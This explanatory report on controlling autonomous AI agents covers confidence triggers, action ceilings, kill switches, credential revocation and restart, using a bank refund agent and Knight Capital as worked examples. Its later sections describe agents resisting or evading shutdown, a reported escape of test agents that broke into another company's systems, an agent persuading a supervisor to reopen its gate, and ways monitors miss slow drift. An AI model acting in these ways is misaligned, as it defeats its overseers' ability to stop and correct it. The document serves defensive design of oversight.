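### Inner and declared confidence

Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, often partly at random. Inner confidence is a measure taken from those probabilities, while declared confidence is the number the model writes when asked how sure it is.

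Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, measure inner confidence by restricting the model to two possible answers. Suppose the refund agent must answer P for "pay" or D for "decline", and the model gives P a probability of 72%, D 18% and all other tokens 10%. The calculation has two steps:

1. Leave out the other tokens and rescale. The probability of paying becomes p = 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8.
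2. Measure the distance from an even split: C = |p − ½| = 0.3.

C runs from 0, when the model is evenly split, to 0.5, when it is certain. It is closely related to entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest when p is one half and falls steadily on both sides, so ranking decisions from highest to lowest C gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest entropy.

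The single-letter answer matters because free text can make a confident model look uncertain. If the model assigned 45% probability each to "refund" and "reimburse", it would look undecided, although both words mean paying and their combined probability is 90%.

A model's declared confidence depends partly on which answer the software happened to pick, because the model writes it after the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by running 500 news items 100 times each, using items for which GPT-4o was close to evenly split between A (good for the share price) and B (bad). For the same item, declared confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 was on average 0.034 higher when the software had picked A than when it had picked B. That is about a third of the standard deviation of declared confidence in their full sample. The bias remained, at 0.022, for items where the model's probabilities favoured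 B.

Declared confidence is also too coarse for a precise trigger. It was exactly 0.8 in more than 35% of cases, so moving a threshold from just below 0.8 to just above it would add over a third of all decisions to the review queue.

### Evidence from financial news

Chen and colleagues first checked whether a model's inner confidence predicts its accuracy. They asked GPT-4o whether each of 100,000 Reuters items, each about a single company, was good or bad for the company's share price, and compared the answer with the share's move between that day's open and close. The items dated from October 2023 to December 2024, and GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could not have memorised what happened next.

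When the answers are split into five equal groups by the model's inner confidence, accuracy rises with each step up in confidence, from about 51% in the least confident group to 64.7% in the most confident.

They then built portfolios from overnight news, buying shares with good news and betting against shares with bad news. Each month they chose the confidence threshold that had worked best on earlier data. The table gives the Sharpe ratio, the measure of return for risk used earlier for the news-trading strategy:

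| News used | Inner confidence | Declared confidence |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence items | 5.15 | 3.71 |
| Low-confidence items | −0.39 | −0.11 |
| All items | 4.24 | 4.24 |

Filtering by inner confidence removed about 18% of the news and produced a statistically significant improvement. Filtering by declared confidence lowered the ratio, though that could be due to chance.

The advantage is smaller among larger companies. When Chen and colleagues excluded companies below the 20th percentile by size on the New York Stock Exchange, the ratios were 2.42 with inner confidence, 2.26 with declared confidence and 2.04 with no filter. The returns also exclude trading costs, which would be high for a portfolio that changes every day.

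These results support using inner confidence to rank decisions, but they provide little evidence about its absolute level. GPT-4o's probabilities were mostly close to 0% or 100%, yet even its most confident group of answers was wrong more than a third of the time. The model may do better on refunds, since share prices depend on much besides the news. The bank would have to measure this on its own disputes, because the study did not cover agents that take actions.

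### Holding uncertain payments

Aldridge and Krawciw apply the idea to fraud screening in what they call Algorithm 2. They prefer a hidden signal partly because fraudsters can study a visible one. If a bank returns a fraud score to merchants, a fraud ring can vary its payments until it learns which ones score well. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate inner confidence for every payment in a period when the bank knows the model was working properly.
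2. Set the threshold at the average for that period minus k standard deviations.
3. Hold any new payment whose confidence is below the threshold, send it to a person, and refer the case for a review of the agent's objective.
4. After a fixed number of payments, recalculate the threshold on the most recent validated period. Order an audit if it has moved materially.

Aldridge and Krawciw suggest entropy, or a payment's distance from the centre of the validated data, as possible signals. Entropy rises as the model becomes less certain, and distance rises as payments become less familiar. A bank that holds payments when the signal is low would therefore need to reverse the sign of either measure, or it would hold its clearest cases and release the doubtful ones.

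Standard deviations are also awkward for setting this threshold. In one test by Chen and colleagues, inner confidence averaged 0.48 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Three standard deviations below the average is about 0.27, which corresponds to a probability between 23% and 77%. But values bunch up near the maximum of 0.5 and trail off below it, so the bank cannot tell from the average and standard deviation how many payments the trigger would hold. A percentile is easier to plan around, because if the bank sets the threshold at the lowest 1% of validated decisions, it can expect to review about 1% of similar cases.

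Algorithm 2 is a kill switch only in a loose sense. It holds single payments while the agent goes on deciding all the others, so an agent that became uncertain about everything would fill the review queue without shutting down. The bank can add a proper stop by counting holds. The refund agent handles 10,000 disputes a day, so a 1% threshold would normally hold about four an hour. If holds were independent, 15 in one hour would happen by chance only about once in three or four years, so the bank could reasonably stop the agent at that point. The bank could also use the count to decide when to review the agent's objective, which would be more practical than making a separate referral for each of the 100 disputes held on an ordinary day.

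Aldridge and Krawciw tested their drift monitors in simulations but report no test of Algorithm 2, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

### Where a confidence trigger fails

The bank may not be able to get the probabilities. Chen and colleagues report that most providers can return them, although closed models usually give only those of the few most likely tokens, which is enough for a choice between two letters. Where a vendor returns none, the bank can ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree, but this is expensive and imprecise. If a model would choose "pay" 95% of the time, ten answers would all agree in about 60% of cases, so ten matching answers cannot distinguish it from a model that is nearly certain.

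Agents that reason before they answer create a subtler problem. Each word of the reasoning affects the words that follow, so by the end the final letter may be almost a formality. Suppose 70% of the agent's possible lines of reasoning end in "pay" and 30% in "decline", and that by the last step the model is always 99% sure. Every run would show an inner confidence of 0.49, close to the maximum. But across all runs the probability of paying is only about 70%, which gives an inner confidence of 0.2. Chen and colleagues express the general point as an identity. For a first token S<sub>1</sub> and a second token S<sub>2</sub>:

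H(S<sub>2</sub>) = H(S<sub>2</sub> | S<sub>1</sub>) + I(S<sub>2</sub>; S<sub>1</sub>)

The total uncertainty about the second token is the average uncertainty that remains once the first token is known, plus the uncertainty that comes from the choice of the first. A reading taken at the end of one run leaves out the uncertainty from that choice. To include it, the bank could repeat the whole run several times or take the reading before any reasoning, though the answer at that stage may be worse.

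A model can also be confident and wrong. MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* criticizes repeated questioning for this reason, since it measures only how consistent a model's answers are. A model's internal confidence has the same limit. In the fraud experiment described earlier, retraining led the model to decline many honest customers in one group, and these mistakes were on average further from the decision boundary than before. A trigger based on low confidence is poorly suited to catching such errors, yet Aldridge and Krawciw rely on one to protect customers during the weeks before chargebacks reveal the outcomes.

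A bank that wants to review its fraud screen's close decisions should measure how far the probability of fraud is from the threshold for declining a payment. Inner confidence measures the distance from one half instead. With the earlier cost matrix, the agent declines a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 9.1%. A payment at 9% is almost exactly on that threshold, but its inner confidence is 0.41, so it looks like a confident decision. A payment at 50% has an inner confidence of zero, although declining it is clearly right on those costs. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest a measure of distance from the threshold as a complement to inner confidence.

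Outsiders may be able to influence the signal without seeing it. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's inner confidence rose when they told it that analysts agreed about a company and fell when they told it that analysts disagreed. Adding unrelated words such as "certainty" or "doubt" had no significant effect. The shifts were small, but they suggest that a customer who wrote "your branch has already confirmed this error" might make the agent more confident as well as more willing to pay. Holding a payment also reveals information, because a fraudster whose payment takes an hour instead of a second learns that the agent's confidence fell below the threshold and can try a different version of the request.

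As with the drift monitors, recalibration can hide a slow decline. Suppose the threshold starts at 0.27 and the agent gradually becomes less certain, so each weekly recalibration lowers the threshold by 0.004. If the bank orders an audit only when the threshold moves by more than 0.02 in one step, it will never order one. After a year the threshold would be about 0.06, and the bank would hold a payment only when the agent was split almost evenly, between 44% and 56%. If the bank instead compared each new threshold with the original, it would order an audit in the sixth week.

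Recalibrating only on validated data is hard to reconcile with the frequent updates Aldridge and Krawciw want, because the bank needs weeks of chargebacks to confirm that a period was sound. It must either use a threshold about a month out of date or recalibrate on decisions that nobody has yet verified. One compromise is to let recent data raise the threshold automatically, which holds more payments, but require a person's approval to lower it.

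### Action ceilings

An action ceiling limits the damage whether or not the agent is confident. Aldridge and Krawciw define two. If v(a) is the value of an action, the agent may take it alone only if

v(a) ≤ κ

where κ is the limit for one action. The total over a rolling period must also stay within a second limit, K:

Σ v(a) ≤ K

A person must approve any action above κ. A breach of K stops the agent from acting alone until staff have reviewed it. People outside the agent's development team set both limits, and they set them lower for agents that act without supervision or whose mistakes are hard to reverse. Actions with no price, such as suspending an account, get a score on a severity scale.

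The $500 approval rule in the earlier example was a ceiling on single refunds. Suppose the bank lowers it to $200 and adds a limit of $20,000 on total refunds in any rolling hour. The agent normally pays about 208 refunds an hour at an average of $60, or about $12,500, which leaves $7,500 of headroom.

Now suppose a faulty update raises the average refund to $150, with no single refund above $200. Every payment still passes the first limit. The agent is now paying $31,250 an hour, or $312.50 a minute more than usual. As ordinary refunds drop out of the rolling hour and larger ones replace them, the total after t minutes is

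12,500 + 312.5t

The rolling total reaches $20,000 after 24 minutes. By then the bank has paid $7,500 more than it normally would have, which is exactly the headroom. Any sudden rise large enough to trip the ceiling does so after about $7,500 of excess payments, because the rolling total equals the normal amount plus the excess. A faster failure trips the ceiling sooner.

The weakness is a smaller rise that never uses up the headroom. At 208 refunds an hour, the average has to exceed $96 before the hourly ceiling trips at all. A second ceiling over a longer period, set closer to normal spending, catches many of these cases. The table adds a limit of $330,000 in any rolling 24 hours, 10% above the normal $300,000:

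| New average refund | Excess per hour | Hourly ceiling trips after | Daily ceiling trips after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $2,083 | Never | 14.4 hours |
| $95 | $7,292 | Never | 4.1 hours |
| $100 | $8,333 | 54 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| $150 | $18,750 | 24 minutes | 1.6 hours |

With only the hourly ceiling, an agent whose refunds averaged $95 could cost the bank an extra $175,000 a day indefinitely. The daily ceiling limits the extra cost to $30,000 a day. It would still not be triggered by the original example of drift, from 5,000 to 5,500 refunds a day, because that brings the daily total to the $330,000 ceiling but not above it.

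Ceilings are slower than a well-tuned statistical test. The sequential test described earlier would detect the jump to $150 in about six minutes, at a cost of about $1,800. But that test depends on assumptions about how refunds normally vary. The ceiling only requires adding up refunds, and it limits the loss even if every other monitor has failed.

These figures assume that refunds arrive evenly through the day. If the busiest hour were 60% above average, normal refunds alone would reach $20,000. The bank could set a different limit for each hour, because a single limit high enough for lunchtime would be far too high at night.

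The agent must also stay stopped after it trips the ceiling. If the software only delayed each refund until the rolling total had room for it, a faulty agent would go on paying $20,000 an hour. That is $180,000 a day more than normal, and nothing would require anyone to investigate.

A bank with several agents also needs a combined ceiling. Ten refund agents with the same limits would have $75,000 of hourly headroom between them. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that if they all use one vendor's model, a single update could push them all towards their limits at once.

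Statements are harder to limit than payments. A ceiling on payments would not have covered Air Canada's chatbot, whose false statement led a customer to buy full-price tickets. The tribunal awarded him $812.02. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore extend v(a) to cover what customers can reasonably be expected to do when they rely on an agent's statement. They do not explain how software would estimate that amount during a conversation. It would be simpler to list the topics on which a wrong answer could be expensive, such as fee waivers and refund deadlines, and let the agent use only approved wording for them.

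### What happens after a trigger

The bank also has to choose a default action, the one its software takes when a trigger fires and nobody has yet looked at the case. The same default can be cheap for one agent and harmful for another:

| Default action | Trading agent | Fraud screen | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent | Misses some trades | Leaves payments without a decision | Leaves about 417 disputes an hour for staff |
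| Hold the action | The price may move | The customer waits at the checkout | The customer waits for the money |
| Refuse the action | Misses one trade | Turns away some honest customers | Rejects some valid claims |
| Hand it to a person | Often too slow | Works for a small share of payments | Works well if staff have time |

Halting new trades is usually cheap because the firm loses only the profit it expected from them and can resume the next day. The trading monitor described earlier raised false alarms on about 2.4 of the 252 trading days in a year. If the firm halted the agent for the whole day each time, it would lose about 1% of the agent's expected annual profit, and no customer would notice.

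But a halt does not undo trades the agent has already made. Aldridge and Krawciw illustrate the danger with Situational Awareness, a human-run hedge fund. Its positions in listed shares reportedly reached four times the capital behind them, and in July 2026 it had to sell the whole portfolio at a discount after AI-related stocks fell. A ban on new purchases would not have reduced those holdings. A leveraged trading agent therefore needs a second default that reduces its positions in steps, at loss levels the firm has set in advance.

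Automatically declining payments harms customers immediately. Suppose a fraud screen holds 1,000 payments, 40 of them fraudulent. Suppose also that each missed fraud costs the bank $100 and each false decline costs it $10, the same ratio as in the earlier cost matrix. Approving all the payments would cost $4,000, while declining them all would cost $9,600 and turn away 960 honest customers. If reviewers made no mistakes, checking every payment would be the cheapest option as long as each check cost less than $4.

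The cheaper choice depends on the share of fraud. If half the held payments were fraudulent, declining them all would cost $5,000 and approving them all $50,000. On these figures, a perfect check saves the most, about $9 per payment, at the decision boundary of 9.1%. At a fraud probability of 1%, it saves only $1. Human review is therefore a sensible default for close decisions, as Aldridge and Krawciw recommend, but it is expensive to review everything the model flags as unusual.

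The refund agent falls between these cases. A customer can usually wait an hour for a refund, so holding a doubtful one does little harm and a short halt is tolerable. Refusing a doubtful refund is worse, because a customer with a valid claim may give up. A long halt also creates legal problems when a dispute falls under Regulation E, because the deadline for a preliminary decision and a 45-day limit for the final one keep running while the agent is off.

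Triggers that often raise false alarms should lead to mild responses by default. After a drift alarm, the bank could cut the refund agent's ceiling from $200 to $50 while staff replay saved disputes, and halt the agent only if the replay confirms the drift. A breach of the hourly ceiling should be rare in normal operation, so it can justify an immediate halt.

Any default that relies on human reviewers also needs a limit on the queue. Ten reviewers who take five minutes per case can handle 120 cases an hour. If a trigger sends them 250 an hour, more than 1,000 customers will be waiting by the end of an eight-hour shift, and for many of them the delay will amount to a refusal. The bank should decide beforehand what happens to cases that nobody opens in time. It might release small refunds to customers with long, clean records, keep the rest on hold, and treat the backlog itself as a reason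 to stop the agent.

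## How a kill switch carries out a stop

Besides the trigger, scope and mechanism, a kill switch needs an authority, the person or software allowed to order the stop. For the refund agent, this might be the supervisor on duty. The bank has to decide all four in advance.

Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping is an institutional practice that needs authority and evidence as well as a switch. One of Perez's examples involves an escalator's stop button, which is about the simplest kill switch there is. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes. None of them pressed the marked button, which anyone was free to use, and he died ten days later. A bank should therefore name a person on each shift whose job is to order a stop, while also letting others do so.

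A kill switch has to work without the agent's cooperation. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) compares it to emergency-stop buttons and the control rods of a nuclear reactor, where controls outside the running process can halt it. A message telling the refund agent to stop paying is not a kill switch, because the agent might misread it or keep paying.

### Pauses, circuit breakers, rollbacks and withdrawals

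People use the term loosely. The trade publication TechTarget, for example, counts pauses and circuit breakers as types of kill switch. The differences matter because each measure leaves something different in place:

| Measure | What it does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends a session or queue | Valid credentials and unfinished work, ready to resume |
| Circuit breaker | Cuts off one function automatically at a set limit | The rest of the agent |
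| Rollback | Reverses past actions or restores an earlier version | Possibly an agent that is still running |
| Model withdrawal | Takes the vendor's model out of service | The bank's credentials, queues and scheduled jobs |
| Kill switch | Removes the agent's ability to act | The effects of its past actions |

Withdrawing a model does not always stop the agents that run on it. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. A bank whose refund agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost the model, but the agent's credentials and queued payments would have stayed valid. If the bank's software had switched automatically to another model, the agent would have kept paying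 refunds under a decision policy that nobody had approved.

### How abruptly to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains them for robot arms. In category 0, the robot loses power immediately and its joints brake as fast as they can, so the arm may leave its planned path. In category 1, the robot stays on its path under power until it stands still, then loses power. Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, engineers may use categories 0 and 1, but not category 2, to shut a machine down when there is danger.

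For an AI agent, the equivalent of power is permission to act:

| Category | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | Close the gate and revoke credentials at once, whatever the agent is doing |
| 1 | Accept no new disputes, finish the payments under way, then close the gate and revoke credentials |
| 2 | Tell the agent to wait, with its credentials still valid |

A category 1 stop of the refund agent costs the bank little. At the agent's normal pace, thirty seconds of grace lets through about two refunds, or roughly $100. In the earlier failure, where the average refund rose to $150, it would let through about $260. The grace period also leaves the bank with fewer half-finished payments to sort out. But the wind-down depends on a system that may be faulty, so the bank needs a timer that cuts off access after thirty seconds whether or not the agent has finished. If the bank suspects that an outsider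 has taken control of the agent, it should use a category 0 stop.

A trading agent may need the controlled stop more. If it has bought one share and is about to sell another as a hedge, stopping it immediately leaves the firm exposed to the risk that the sale was meant to offset.

### Finding the instances and closing the gate

If the refund agent breaches its hourly ceiling and the bank orders a full stop, staff need to know what is running. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent instance as the model and its supporting software set up for one user, with its own history, tools and memory. The paper compares an instance to a running program, which an operating system tracks by a process number. The refund agent handles 10,000 disputes a day, so if each takes three minutes, about 20 instances are running at any moment. Each may also have started sub-agents,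 such as one that searches past transactions and another that writes to the customer.

The bank should keep a live register of every agent instance so that nobody has to compile one during an emergency. An instance missing from the register, perhaps a copy that an engineer started for a test, could keep running after the stop. Even a leading AI company can lose track of its agents. Perez reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents.

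The gate should close immediately, without waiting for a full count of instances. A closed gate refuses every refund request, including those from unlisted instances. If the bank ended processes first and left the gate open, any instance it had missed would keep paying refunds while staff searched for it.

The gate must also receive the order to close. TechTarget recommends pushing stop commands out immediately, because software that checks for them periodically reacts more slowly. It also advises locking any agent that loses contact with the control system. The bank could set the gate to close if it doesn't receive a new permission signal every five seconds.

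Closing the gate blocks new requests but doesn't cancel those that have already passed through it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how an apparently complete stop can fail. Before the shutdown, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still turn the reservation into a completed action.

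The same thing could happen at the bank. If the payment system sends refunds in batches every ten minutes, about 35 of them, worth $2,100, could be waiting when the gate closes. The bank therefore needs a second barrier, which Zhu and Wang call a fence, inside the payment system. The fence rejects any payment that relies on the agent's cancelled authority, even if the agent requested it before the stop.

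Zhu and Wang tested this in a few simulated runs without real providers. When they only cancelled the task, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through both times. It also went through when they withdrew the agent's authority without installing a fence. The system rejected the action in both runs that added a fence, and in two others that simulated a restart and a leftover process. Zhu and Wang report that *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found similar gaps in the stop controls of agent frameworks, including cancelled tasks that kept running and work that ran twice.

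### Revoking credentials and ending sub-agents

The gate holds the key to the payment system, but the agent uses other credentials to read accounts, write to customers and call the vendor's model. If the bank leaves those credentials valid after a stop, an instance that is still running could read private data or promise customers refunds.

Revocation can take time to spread. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* makes this point about tasks that have lost their connection, and recommends short-lived permissions and a live check before each high-risk action. Suppose a sub-agent held its own payment token, and the payment system accepted the token until it expired, without checking whether the bank had revoked it. If the bank revoked a new one-hour token, the sub-agent could still pay about 208 refunds at the normal pace, worth $12,500, compared with three or four if the token lasted one minute.

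Revoking an agent's credentials does not delete its identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that the identity can keep its registration and trusted connections after revocation, which leaves a dormant threat. The bank should revoke the credentials at once, then delete the identity if it decides not to bring the agent back. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats revocation as a legal act that ends the agent's authority to act for its principal. The bank should also tell its card processor about the revocation, because an outside company can refuse a copied credential only once it has received that notice.

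A kill switch also needs to stop an agent's sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a terminated supervisor agent whose sub-agents keep running unseen, and says that the stop signal should pass down to them. That works for the sub-agents the bank knows about. For the others, the bank could use the scheme in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), in which sub-agents' credentials lapse unless their parent agent regularly proves that it is still running. With a 30-second interval, a sub-agent could act for only about half a minute after its parent stopped.

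The bank can also stop too much. If its fraud team uses the same transaction-search sub-agent, shutting it down would disrupt work unrelated to refunds. *VERA* (2026) proposes cancelling only the particular delegation, so a sub-agent with another valid source of authority stays active.

Finally, the bank ends the agent's processes. Software that manages servers commonly replaces any process that ends unexpectedly, so staff must first set the required number of instances to zero, or new ones will appear within seconds. If the bank left the old instances running, they would keep retrying their blocked requests and could resume paying as soon as someone reopened the gate.

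### Half-finished refunds

To pay a refund, the bank's software might reserve the amount, write a ledger entry, send the money and notify the customer. A stop can fall between any two of these steps. If it comes after the ledger entry but before the payment, the records will show a refund that the customer never received. If the software pays before it writes the entry, a stop between the two could lead someone to pay the customer again.

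*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a remedy from database engineering called a saga, which divides a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with an operation that undoes it. The bank's software could release a reservation, reverse a ledger entry or debit a mistaken payment. The paper criticises an earlier system for relying on a prompted language model to find the inputs for these operations, because the model may invent them. Fixed code is a better way to find them, especially when the bank has just stopped the agent for making bad decisions.

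Some actions cannot be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions into those that software can reverse fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. It gives email as an example: "An email sent cannot be unsent." A refund is partly reversible, because the customer may have spent the money. A message promising a refund is irreversible, and the bank may have to honour the promise.

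The bank should not assume that its agent software can reverse anything. Of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 offered any way to roll back. The survey warns that a restarted agent may repeat actions that cannot be reversed. A common protection is to give every refund a unique reference number and have the payment system pay out at most once per number.

Staff will not know straight away whether some refunds have gone through. Zhu and Wang's shutdown procedure has three possible results: stopped, not stopped and indeterminate. A missing reply always counts as indeterminate. Staff at the bank could likewise mark each interrupted refund as paid, cancelled or unknown, and check the unknown ones with the payment system before anyone pays them again.

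### Records, backup and restart

Ending a process erases its working memory, so the bank should first copy that memory, including the conversation and pending requests. Taking time to make the copy is safe because the agent can no longer pay anyone. The bank should keep the copy with the version log and a note of who ordered the stop, when and why. Without these records, staff may never learn whether a vendor's update, a broken tool or an attack caused the failure.

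Customers will keep sending about 417 disputes an hour after the stop. At five minutes per dispute, the bank would need about 35 people working at any time to replace the agent. If a simple rules engine paid the 4,000 clear disputes out of the 10,000 a day in the earlier example, about 21 people could handle the rest. A backup agent would need fewer staff, but if it used the same vendor's model, it might have the same fault. A bank with no backup will be under pressure to restart the agent before anyone has found the cause.

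Some factory machines, if left switched on during a power cut, can start without warning when the power returns. Large electric motors therefore often have a circuit breaker that keeps the power off until somebody resets it. The bank's gate should likewise stay closed after a server reboots until an authorised person opens it.

Perez finds that current legal provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect the conditions for starting again, and cites the return of Fable 5 as a better example. Access came back in stages, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the government's order. For the refund agent, reasonable conditions would be that:

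- staff have found and fixed the cause;
- the agent's decisions on saved disputes match the validated baseline;
- every interrupted refund has a known outcome;
- the agent has new credentials.

The backlog can cause a second stop. After eight hours without an agent or a backup, more than 3,300 disputes would be waiting. If the agent cleared them in an hour and paid half of them at the usual average, it would pay out about $100,000, five times its hourly ceiling, even if every decision were correct. The bank should release old disputes gradually.

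### Kill functionality in electronic trading

Trading firms have more experience with such stops than anyone who runs AI agents, and regulators have written some of the requirements into law. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. A firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Its compliance staff must either have direct access to the function or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

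Article 12 covers only unfilled orders. Cancelling them does not undo completed trades or prevent an algorithm from sending new orders. To make it possible to stop new orders, Article 5 requires firms to develop and test their algorithms so that they can be switched off, where necessary, in stressed markets. The refund agent's equivalent of Article 12 would be emptying the payment queue, which achieves little while the gate is open.

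A stop can be narrow. The trading-software company CQG built its *Emergency Controls* page to meet the EU rules, and it lets users cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm. Trading venues have their own kill functionality too. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a firm that is technically unable to delete its own orders can ask the venue to delete them.

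The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires brokers to have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear erroneous or duplicated. This is closer to a combination of an execution gate and an action ceiling than to a kill switch, which the rule does not mention. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explain that only the broker may adjust its financial limits during the day. A company that trades through the broker cannot raise its own limit, even if the two belong to the same group.

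### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost control of its order router for 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function. When trading opened, the missed server ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders were complete.

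While handling 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

All four parts of a kill switch were missing or incomplete:

| Part | What happened at Knight |
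|---|---|
| Trigger | The account that received the trades had a $2 million limit, but it was not linked to any automatic control |
| Authority | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| Scope | Staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from |
| Mechanism | Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally |

The positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so the trades would have passed the $2 million limit in about one second. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, which makes their absence here harder to explain. Its main risk monitor relied on people to watch a screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails reporting an error that named Power Peg. Knight had not designed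 these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point they rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. If they had disconnected the router first, the same mistake would have cost nothing.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

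### When the agent can reach the switch

Knight's router followed fixed rules and did not hand work to other agents. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* argues that AI agents are harder to stop because they don't follow fixed rules and can hand work to other agents. The article criticises UC Berkeley's risk-management standard for agents, which recommends emergency shutdowns and human checkpoints.

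Much of the objection concerns delegation. By the time someone orders a stop, an agent may have passed tasks to other agents, distributed access keys and started parallel work. "Killing the parent does not recall the children," the article says. It adds that an agent can resist shutdown without intending to, because an agent optimising for a goal may treat shutdown as an obstacle to work around. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests.

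The obvious fix is to put the switch outside the agent's permissions. The refund agent should not be able to change the gate's rules, block the stop signal or issue credentials. Its sub-agents should get their credentials only from a bank system that records which agent started them, so that the bank can cancel the whole group's credentials. The US market access rule applies the same principle by giving the broker exclusive control over its customers' limits. The Stanford article proposes layered controls, in which a rate limiter restricts the damage before anyone needs the kill switch and a quarantine isolates the agent afterwards. It reports no tests of these controls.

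This reply largely answers the problem of an agent tampering with its own switch, but some indirect routes remain. If the bank uses a coding agent to maintain the gate's software, that agent can change the switch even though the refund agent cannot, so a person should approve every change. The refund agent might also send a supervisor a persuasive but wrong explanation of why the gate should reopen, which is a good reason to base the decision on replayed disputes instead of the agent's account.

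Work delegated to other companies is harder to stop. Zhu and Wang point out that nobody can confirm a stop at an outside service that provides no way to query, block or time out the work it has accepted. The bank's only real protection is to prevent the agent from delegating to such services.

### Would an agent accept interruption?

TechTarget claims that an agent with the option to ignore a kill switch will always do so. The theory is less pessimistic. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that is unsure whether an action would benefit a person. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If U is the action's value to the person, and the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), because the person blocks every harmful action. This is never less than the value of acting or switching off:

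E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the refund agent estimates that a set of payments has a 60% chance of being worth $100 to the bank and a 40% chance of costing it $100. Acting is worth $20 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. Waiting for a human who would block the payments only if they would lose money is worth $60 on average, so an agent that cared only about the bank's interests would prefer to let a human control the switch.

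The result depends on the agent's uncertainty, its goal and the supervisor's judgement. An agent that was certain the payments were good would gain nothing by waiting. If the supervisor decided wrongly with probability q, waiting would be worth 60 − 100q dollars, so acting without waiting would be worth more if q exceeded 40%. An agent with a different goal, such as closing as many disputes as possible, might have no reason to wait.

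An agent that learns from rewards may learn to avoid interruptions if they reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows that some learning methods do not have this flaw. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice next, even if a person interrupts it. Sarsa, a related method that learns from what the agent really did next, needs a small modification to avoid the flaw.

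A bank cannot check whether a vendor's language model meets the conditions of either theory, so it should not rely on the agent to comply with a stop. If the bank itself trains the refund agent further on past disputes, it should leave out any that were interrupted by a stop, or at least not score them as failures. Otherwise, the agent could learn to avoid whatever tends to make supervisors stop it, including behaviour that only makes its mistakes easier to notice.

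## How the three controls work together and where they fail

Aldridge and Krawciw require firms to run policy-stability monitoring, compliance agents and kill switches together, but they test only the monitoring. The case for combining all three therefore rests on an argument with three premises:

- Each control misses some failures.
- The controls miss different failures, so one can catch what another lets through.
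- An alarm leads to a stop before the harm becomes serious.

The blind spots described so far leave little doubt that each control misses something. The other two premises are less secure.

### Which control should catch which failure

| Failure | Example at the bank | Control that should catch it | Why the others may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | Refunds creep up from 5,000 to 5,500 a day | Monitoring, against the original baseline | Every refund obeys the rules, and the daily total stays within its ceiling |
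| Single forbidden action | The agent tries to pay $900 without approval | Compliance agent at the gate | One payment barely changes the statistics, and a later stop cannot recall the money |
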